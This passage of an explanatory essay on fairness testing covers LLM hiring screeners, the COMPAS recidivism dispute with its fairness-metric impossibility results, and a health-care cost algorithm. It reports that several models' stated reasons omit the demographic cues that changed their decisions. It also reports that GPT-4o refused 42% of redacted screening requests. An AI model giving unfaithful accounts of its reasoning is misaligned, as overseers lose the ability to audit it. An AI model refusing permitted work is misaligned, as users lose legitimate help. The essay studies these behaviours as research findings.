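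Deleting the words made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy roughly the same. But some occupations still had very large gaps, and the gaps still tended to disadvantage the gender in the minority there. Depending on the classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap in women's favour was 0.82 to 0.86 before the deletions and 0.71 to 0.74 after.

The edited text still revealed gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict it, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation so that occupation could not help the prediction. The classifiers were correct 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The most revealing words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", none of which was on the blocklist. These could be added, but so many words in the vocabulary correlated with gender that the researchers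 considered it infeasible to delete them all.

The study could not determine how much of the remaining gap came from how people write about themselves and how much from real differences, such as men and women specialising in different kinds of surgery. Its classifiers were also far simpler than the large language models that employers can now ask whether to interview someone.

### How a name-swap test works

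The usual test of a language model that screens applicants is a copy of an older experiment on human employers, in which researchers send out matching applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran it on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026:

1. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs.
2. For each posting they wrote four pairs of applicant profiles, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
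3. They showed the model one profile at a time, together with the posting, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview.
4. They set aside the pairs in which both profiles got the same answer. In the rest, they compared how often only the White name got a yes with how often only the Black name did.

For GPT-3.5, the oldest model, only the White name got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. With b and c as the two counts, it computes

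χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 95% level.

GPT-3.5 favoured White names, as human employers had in the earlier experiments. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct their models first overshot and later came closer to neutral, but they did not test this explanation. An employer that assumed its model favoured White or male applicants and adjusted for it could easily worsen a disparity against those applicants, whom Title VII also protects.

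The gap can also be small even when many decisions change. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. If they had cancelled out completely, the model would have passed, even though changing the name would still have changed the decision in thousands of pairs.

The result also depends on which names are used. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and treats the group labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not as facts about the people who have it. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) that a name also signals education, income and citizenship, so a gap in results between two sets of names may partly reflect class.

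### Telling the model to ignore a trait, and removing it

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little more than a résumé, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less.

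The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a culture description from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, which Karvonen and Marks had suspected was the cause, made little difference. With three commercial models, asking for step-by-step reasoning eliminated the gap, but telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer that tests its instruction on a prompt without such details therefore learns little about how the instruction will work in the system it uses.

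Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared telling models to ignore a candidate's name with removing the name. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format on a scale of 1 to 10, under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard the name and not to infer gender from it had no significant effect. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the difference in the four models that could be compared. The fifth, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the redacted requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

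The success of redaction here is less impressive than it looks, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Without it, the models received the same text twice. (They still gave different scores 17% of the time because of random variation.) A name-swap test therefore always passes after redaction, whatever else is wrong with the system, so an employer that reports a clean result has shown only that its redaction software works.

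### What a redacted résumé still reveals

Real résumés differ in more than the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies stereotypically associated with men or women from four ethnic groups, and left the qualifications unchanged.

The 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested tended to rank the Chinese and Caucasian men's versions of the résumés highest and the Malay and Indian women's versions lowest. Stated languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while identifying gender took several clues together. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for identifying gender, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 when it saw only languages, 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was also added and 0.98 when hobbies were included too. The researchers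 chose markers that were easy to recognise, and they present the results as a measure of how susceptible the models are, not as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) varied only the prose about community involvement and interests in 620 résumés for Australian jobs. They kept the line listing languages identical because an employer can easily redact it. Nine models still identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time. The models always did so when the cues were explicit, and did so 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the cues were faint.

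This had no detectable effect on hiring recommendations. Any common difference in scores between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. The result for shortlisting is weak evidence, because the applicants were so well qualified that most models shortlisted all of them and no disparity could appear. The scores are better evidence that a model can recognise an applicant's background without acting on it. The two studies may disagree because languages influenced the models more than hobbies did. When Tan and colleagues varied only the stated language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tried.

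Chen and Xiao also showed how a badly designed test can create a disparity. They asked models to choose between a résumé with a section on community and interests and the same résumé without one. When they did not allow ties, the ratio of selection rates in one comparison with Anglo applicants was 0.39, less than half of what the four-fifths rule requires. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. Tan and colleagues had allowed ties and run every comparison in both orders, so this problem doesn't explain their results.

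Education can also reveal race. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to anonymised résumés. The group was from either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a mostly white one nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The models they tested favoured the candidates from the Black institutions, even when instructed to avoid bias.

Karvonen and Marks reduced this gap by editing the model instead of the résumé. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts that signalled one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference to find the direction u in which the two groups differ. During screening they then adjusted every activation v:

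v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, whether the clue was a name or a college. It brought racial and gender gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on a test of general knowledge. An employer can make this edit only with access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

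### Disadvantage that a name swap misses

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men apply for a job. The system rejects everyone with a career gap and approves half of the remaining women and half of the remaining men. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap, it approves 350 women and 450 men, an impact ratio of 0.78. A name-swap test would not detect this disparity, because the two versions of each résumé have the same career history and so always get the same answer. The test would also miss a system that marks down certain schools.

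De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that swapping the name and pronouns in a biography for those of the other gender shows what a classifier would predict for the same biography with those words changed. It can't show what would happen if the person were of the other gender, because much else in the biography might then differ too.

Keita and colleagues measured the effect of phrasing separately from that of the name, title and pronouns in the header. They took 300 résumés and independently varied the header and a few descriptive phrases, which were either stereotypically male ("decisive", "technical lead") or stereotypically female ("empathetic", "people manager"). Four models, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, then estimated a salary for each version.

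| Model | Male header instead of female, same wording | Male-coded wording instead of female-coded, same header |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

GPT-4o-mini would have passed a name-swap test, although its estimates still depended on gendered wording. When the researchers repeated the experiment with each model acting as a senior HR expert, male-coded wording again raised the estimates of all four models, but the header had a significant effect only in Llama.

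The percentages are small, and the models are older or smaller. Some of the phrases may also be relevant to pay, since a technical lead often earns more than a people manager. The experiment didn't measure how often real women use the wording, so it doesn't show whether the wording disadvantages them. But in the full study of 2,484 résumés and five models, every model gave the male version a higher average salary estimate. The newer models in the interview tests mostly favoured women, so passing a test of interview decisions is not good evidence about pay.

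### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many screening systems give a short explanation with each decision, and an employer might search these for words such as "woman" or "Black". Karvonen and Marks tried this on models that had significant gaps in interview rates. Neither a keyword search nor a review by another language model found any mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of them.

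Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that affect a model's decisions but go unmentioned in its explanations. One language model reads a sample of 30 applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision. Software then produces two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compares the decisions using McNemar's test. Where the decision changed, another model checks whether the explanation cited the factor as a reason. The researchers report a factor as an unmentioned bias if its effect is statistically significant and no more than 30% of those explanations cite it.

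In a hiring task, five of the seven models tested favoured women without mentioning this in their explanations, and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a job that did not require Spanish. In a separate test on loans, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed one of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Anyone who read only one of the explanations would have seen an ordinary financial reason.

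Scanning explanations for words can also flag the wrong model. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often mentioned a demographic detail only to say it was irrelevant. A scan would flag Grok far more often, but both models favoured Black-sounding names in hiring by about 3 points without citing the names as a reason.

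The automated search can test only factors that the first model suggests, and rewriting an application sometimes changes more than intended. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors for that reason. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, so a person still has to judge whether an effect is unfair.

Requiring an explanation doesn't reliably make the decision fairer. When Tan and colleagues asked models to give reasons before deciding, some models improved and others got worse. On a scale of 0 to 1, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 in one setting and from 0.063 to 0.072 in the other.

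### The case for redaction and its main cost

Redaction is still worth doing in most cases. It closes one direct route to discrimination. An employer may not know whether the model favours men or women, and this can change when the supplier updates the model, but redaction works in either case. In *Bias in Bios* it narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, and in the Japanese study it worked where an instruction had failed. Also deleting everything about activities and interests would hide more, but it would remove some evidence of ability. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a recruiter might reasonably value membership of a robotics club.

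As with any blocklist that deletes a protected characteristic everywhere, the main drawback is that nobody can test for the disparity that remains. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this by recording each person's gender from the pronouns before deleting them. An employer that keeps only the redacted applications can't compare selection rates for women and men, a comparison that New York City's audit law requires for some hiring tools. Without surnames, it can't estimate race either.

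## The COMPAS dispute and the choice among fairness metrics

An employer that keeps data on its applicants' race and sex still has to choose which fairness test to use. In the opening section's table, one hiring system passed one standard test and failed two others on the same applicants. The best-known dispute over which test to use concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Broward County, Florida, mainly uses it to help decide whether to release people before trial.

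ProPublica reported that Northpointe (now Equivant), the developer of COMPAS, derives its scores from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the inputs. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

### The same defendants, two verdicts

In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are its counts for Black and white defendants:

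| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (flagged ÷ non-reoffenders) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (not flagged ÷ reoffenders) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffenders' share of the flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |

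A flag counts against the defendant, so a false positive is a person who was flagged as dangerous but not arrested again. This happened to Black defendants nearly twice as often as to white defendants. The software failed to flag people who did reoffend far more often when they were white. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that these rates do not account for the groups' different base rates. The company preferred to measure the share of flagged defendants who went on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own counts, that share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is close to predictive parity. Individual scores also corresponded to nearly the same reoffending rates in both groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that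 among defendants who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

ProPublica's dataset contains too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this and puts the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants at 36.2%, down from 45.1%. The correction changes the developer's measure, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, but barely changes ProPublica's measures, the false positive and false negative rates.

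### Why both sides could be right

Take a group of N people in which a share p reoffend. The tool flags a share TPR of the reoffenders, so it makes N × p × TPR correct flags. If PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

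In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain the dispute. It holds for any yes-or-no prediction. For the hiring system in the opening table, "approved" replaces "flagged" and "qualified" replaces "reoffended", and the false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 0.15 for Group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.15 for Group B. The rates match only because the share of approved applicants who are qualified is lower in Group B. If that share had been 90% in both groups, with the same true positive rate, Group B's false positive rate would have been 6.7%.

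For COMPAS, the identity gives a false positive rate of 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants. Black defendants' higher base rate multiplies their false positive rate by 1.63 relative to that of white defendants. Their higher true positive rate multiplies it by another 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV partly offsets these increases.

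So a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates of some kind in Broward County, but the base rates did not require these particular ones. Northpointe could in principle have equalized the false positive rates and kept predictive parity, but Chouldechova calculates that the tool would then have missed around 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

### The exact conditions

Chouldechova's result covers a single cutoff. If two groups have different base rates, a tool cannot have the same PPV, the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both. The identity leaves one useful way out, which is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its false positive rate is zero in every group whatever the base rates are. (A tool that flags only the wrong people escapes too.)

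Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group who receive a score of 30%, say, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
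- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration and the two balance conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its non-reoffenders and y the average score of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-reoffender scores 0% and every reoffender 100%.

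The result applies to human judges as well as software, because the proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the scores. Equal base rates make the three conditions achievable but do not guarantee them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two groups with the same average risk, one with more people at the high end. A single cutoff flags more of that group and produces more false positives in it.

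Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR but have different base rates, their selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the system picks qualified people no more often than unqualified ones. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a model's inputs. When base rates differ, data that contains no information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome either. A blocklist that removed all such information would therefore remove everything the model could use to make predictions.

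### What equal error rates measure

Research papers often call demographic parity "independence", equal error rates "separation" and calibration "sufficiency", as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does. These names make it hard to see how different the underlying complaints are.

Equal error rates address the complaint of a person who would not have reoffended but was more likely to be wrongly flagged because of her group. ProPublica's case rests on this complaint. Chouldechova illustrates the effect with a hypothetical flag that adds 12 months to a sentence. On the Broward figures, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve on average 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or 2.6 months, more than white defendants who do not reoffend. Black reoffenders would serve 2.4 months more than white reoffenders. Longer criminal records do not explain the whole gap, since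 the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes the main objection. An error rate is an average over a whole group, so it depends on the group's mix of low-risk and high-risk people as well as on how the court treats them. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

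Two groups can have different false positive rates even when a court applies the same rule to everyone and knows each defendant's exact risk of reoffending. Suppose that risk is either 10% or 50%, and the court detains everyone whose risk is 50%. Group X has 500 people at each level. Of its 700 non-reoffenders, the court detains 250, or 36%. Group Y has 800 people at 10% and 200 at 50%. Of its 820 non-reoffenders, the court detains 100, or 12%. The false positive rate is about three times as high in Group X as in Group Y.

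The false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offences in one community. Suppose this brings 1,000 more members of Group X before the court, all at 10% risk, and the court releases them all. Group X's false positive rate falls from 36% to 16%, but nobody in Group X is better off. The two researchers could also equalise false positive rates in the Broward data by blurring Black defendants' scores until the scores were barely better than random.

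This is a strong argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but a weaker one against caring about the gap. The 250 people in Group X still went to jail for crimes they would not have committed, and a county can reasonably want to know that its policy places this burden mostly on one group.

### One cutoff for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel instead recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cutoff to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how the alternatives would affect violent crime, using data on 3,377 Broward defendants and their own risk model, which did not use race. For each fairness constraint, they found the rule that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, and then compared those rules.

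With a single cutoff, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. Equalising the false positive rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and equalising the detention rates would raise it by an estimated 9%. Either change would require different cutoffs by race. A Black defendant could then go free while an equally risky white defendant stayed in jail. US courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, to such a rule.

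These estimates rely on arrests being a fair record of crime. Chouldechova points out that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often, both the risk scores and these estimates will be inaccurate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only violent offences, for which arrests match victims' reports fairly well.

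### How a calibrated score can discriminate

Calibration lets a judge treat two people with the same score alike, whatever their race. Without it, the judge has a reason to discount the score for one group. Northpointe's defenders relied on calibration, and educational and psychological testers have long treated it as a standard. It is probably a minimum requirement for any score that people read as a probability.

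But an official can easily satisfy calibration while discriminating. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe one who wants to release every white defendant. An example with round numbers has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, 20% of each group will reoffend, and the court detains anyone who scores above 30%. For Black defendants, the software uses prior arrests and gives 500 people a score of 10%, 250 people 20% and 250 people 40%. For white defendants, it ignores prior arrests and gives everyone 20%. In both groups, each score matches the share of people with that score who will reoffend, yet the court detains 250 Black defendants and no white ones.

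The method also works in reverse. A lender that scores applicants only by neighbourhood can turn down creditworthy Black applicants in poor areas with a perfectly calibrated score, which is close to the old illegal practice of redlining. Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that developers do this on purpose, but a careless choice of inputs can have the same effect. A test of error rates would have flagged the official's scheme, because 150 of the 800 Black non-reoffenders were detained and none of the white ones. Base rates could not explain the gap, because they are equal in this example.

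COMPAS was calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5 because the score did not take sex into account. In this case, a blocklist that excluded sex would have harmed the women it was supposed to protect. Northpointe offered a version for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin does use sex-specific scores, and its Supreme Court accepted them in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because they improve accuracy, though it did not rule on equal protection. Title VII would not let an employer use sex-specific scores in this way.

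### Where demographic parity fits

Demographic parity is met when the same share of each group receives a benefit or burden, regardless of outcomes. Chouldechova considers it suitable for jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, where it would mean flagging equal shares of groups that reoffend at different rates. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, defends it because it needs no record of who was qualified, but advises checking the groups' base rates before enforcing it, since equal selection will produce unequal errors if those rates differ widely.

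A system can satisfy a parity metric while a disparity remains. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates were equal. The system then appeared to reach parity on conventional metrics, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study.

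An organisation can also reach parity by selecting nobody. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because the pass rates differed by race. The city promoted nobody based on the exam, so promotion rates were equal, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had done well. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, based a metric on this case. Their Objective Fairness Index compares the share of each group that the system selects with the share that deserved selection, then takes the difference between groups.

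The index is an average over whole groups, so it has the same weakness as error rates. COMPAS flagged 58.8% of Black defendants, while 51.4% of all Black defendants reoffended. It flagged 34.8% of white defendants, while 39.4% of all white defendants reoffended. The gap between the flagging rate and the reoffending rate therefore differs by 12 percentage points between the two groups, and Briscoe and Gebremedhin conclude that COMPAS is biased even if the arrest records are correct. But the same difference is 18 points for the imaginary court above, which made no errors in estimating risk. That court detains 50% of Group X, where 30% reoffend, and 20% of Group Y, where 18% reoffend.

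### Does the conflict matter in practice?

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which no regulator demands. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models can satisfy several metrics at once if small differences between groups are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The two findings are compatible because the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and a practical tolerance can be far from zero.

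Whether COMPAS could have satisfied both metrics depends on the tolerance. Suppose Northpointe had given Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants. By the identity, 70% of flagged Black defendants would then have reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. The ratio is 0.84, so the tool would pass on both metrics under a tolerance modelled on the four-fifths rule, but it would fail under a tolerance of five percentage points. Equalizing the error rates would probably also require a higher cutoff for Black defendants, which raises a constitutional problem. Bell and colleagues are right that the conflict between metrics often leaves room for compromise, but the law may forbid separate cutoffs, the easiest way to reach one.

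Measuring how far a system departs from each metric seems more useful than asking whether it passes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that this holds for both designers and regulators because a larger imbalance is generally a more serious wrong than a smaller one.

Another reply is to choose by the cost of each error. If only errors carry a cost, the best cutoff is

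t = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

This makes the judgement explicit, which is an advantage, but no easier. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. A ratio of 2.6 puts the cutoff at 28%, and a ratio of 15 puts it at 6%. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, so a 6% cutoff would be below the average risk of both groups. The formula also assumes that errors are equally harmful for everyone, although detaining a child's only carer does more harm than detaining someone without dependants. Weighing harms and benefits doesn't remove the conflicts between metrics either. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness rules based on people's utility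 can also be incompatible when they measure utility against different baselines.

### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

The older theorems show that fairness metrics can conflict with one another. Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that even a single measure of parity can conflict with good overall performance, and identifies three sources of this conflict.

Error rates can differ between groups because one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose the best possible rule still makes errors on 20% of one group and 5% of a second group of equal size. The lowest possible overall error rate is then 12.5%. No rule can reduce the first group's error rate below 20%, so equalizing the rates requires raising the second group's to at least 20%, with no improvement for the first.

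The same happens if the type of model is too limited to capture one group's pattern. A blocklist can create this limit, as the omission of sex from COMPAS illustrates. The remedy is a better model or better inputs, and changing the cutoff will not help.

Than describes the remaining theorem, on learning from limited data, as proof that disparities arise even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists, but the stated bound is weaker. It guarantees that in the worst case the ratio of one group's error to the other's averages at least 1/4. Equal errors give a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound, so the bound does not show that the errors must be unequal. A small group does supply fewer examples to learn from, but that point does not need the theorem.

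These results have little bearing on the original dispute. COMPAS made errors on 36% of Black and 33% of white defendants, so its total error rates were already close. ProPublica's complaint was about which kind of error each group suffered, and a total error rate does not distinguish between the two kinds.

### Choosing a metric for a decision

No metric is right for every decision, but the choice need not be arbitrary. It can follow from a few questions, which an organisation should answer before it sees its own results:

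1. **Is there a trustworthy record of the outcome for everyone, including people the system rejected?** If not, error rates and calibration rest on guesses. Start with selection rates, and investigate separately whether the groups differ in qualifications.
2. **What does the decision do to the person?** If a flag leads to jail, compare false positive rates. If it leads to help, such as extra support on probation, the harmful mistake is to miss someone, so compare false negative rates. For a job, compare the chances of qualified applicants.
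3. **Will somebody read the score as a probability?** Then check calibration for every group that the law protects, and check whether the model ignores information that would separate low-risk from high-risk people within a group.
4. **Which corrections are lawful?** A metric that an organisation can satisfy only with different cutoffs by race or sex may be useful for monitoring but illegal as a target.
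5. **How large a gap is acceptable, and is it a ratio or a difference?** Error rates of 1% and 2% differ by one point, and one is double the other.

The organisation should then publish the other metrics too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that studies reporting only one metric can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see.

Pretrial release calls for both calibration and a check on false positive rates. Judges read COMPAS scores as statements of risk, so the scores have to be calibrated by race and by sex, and they were not calibrated by sex. A false positive can put someone in jail, so the county should also track false positive rates by race and treat a gap as a reason to examine the arrest data, the inputs and the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest changes that would reduce the harm without separate cutoffs for each group: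 collect better information, raise the cutoff for everyone, or supervise risky defendants instead of jailing them. Supervision seems the most promising because it makes every false positive less harmful, whichever group has more of them.

Choosing a fairness metric leaves the hardest questions open, including whether an arrest is a fair measure of reoffending, how many people a county may detain to prevent one violent crime, and what anyone owes to a group whose higher base rate is partly the result of past discrimination. It also cannot show whether a particular defendant with a score of 7 would have reoffended.

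## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute checked the scores against arrest records, although an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. A similar problem affected software in US health care that chose patients for extra help by predicting how much their care would cost. In that case, researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could measure how closely cost matched illness.

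### The programme and its algorithm

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex needs, such as those with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease together. Participants get dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating care. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

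Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

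### Illness at equal scores

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements are useful confirmation because recorded diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor.

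Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to show how the gap affected places on the programme. They replaced the healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures the size of the bias better than it predicts what a fairer algorithm would do, because it relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to forecast. It also swapped in only Black patients, although some white patients below the cutoff were probably very ill too.

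Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each score band, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

### Why both checks passed

The algorithm would have passed a blocklist check for race, because race was not an input. A calibration test against cost, the target it predicted, would also have shown little difference between Black and white patients with the same score. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

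Cost was a flawed measure of illness because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including problems with transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Their data do not show how much each contributed.

Suppose full treatment costs $3,000 a year for each chronic condition, and Anna and Beth have four conditions each. Anna gets all the care she needs, which costs $12,000. Beth is paid by the hour and lives far from the clinic, so she gets only two-thirds of the care she needs, which costs $8,000. A model given their past bills predicts both figures exactly. If the programme takes patients with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more, Anna gets a place, but Beth would need six conditions to qualify.

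An auditor who compares predicted with actual costs finds no error for either woman. If everyone in Beth's group has the same limited access to care, the auditor finds no error for the group either. Tests for equal error rates and predictive parity don't detect the problem, because a model that perfectly predicts the recorded outcome passes both, along with calibration. Making the model more accurate would improve its test results without helping Beth.

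The problem can be written as a sum:

prediction − true need = (prediction − recorded outcome) + (recorded outcome − true need)

If Beth's need is valued at the cost of full treatment, the equation becomes −$4,000 = $0 + (−$4,000). Tests that use the recorded outcome measure only the first bracket. All of the bias here is in the second bracket, and it cannot be detected from predictions and costs alone.

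### Retraining on a different target

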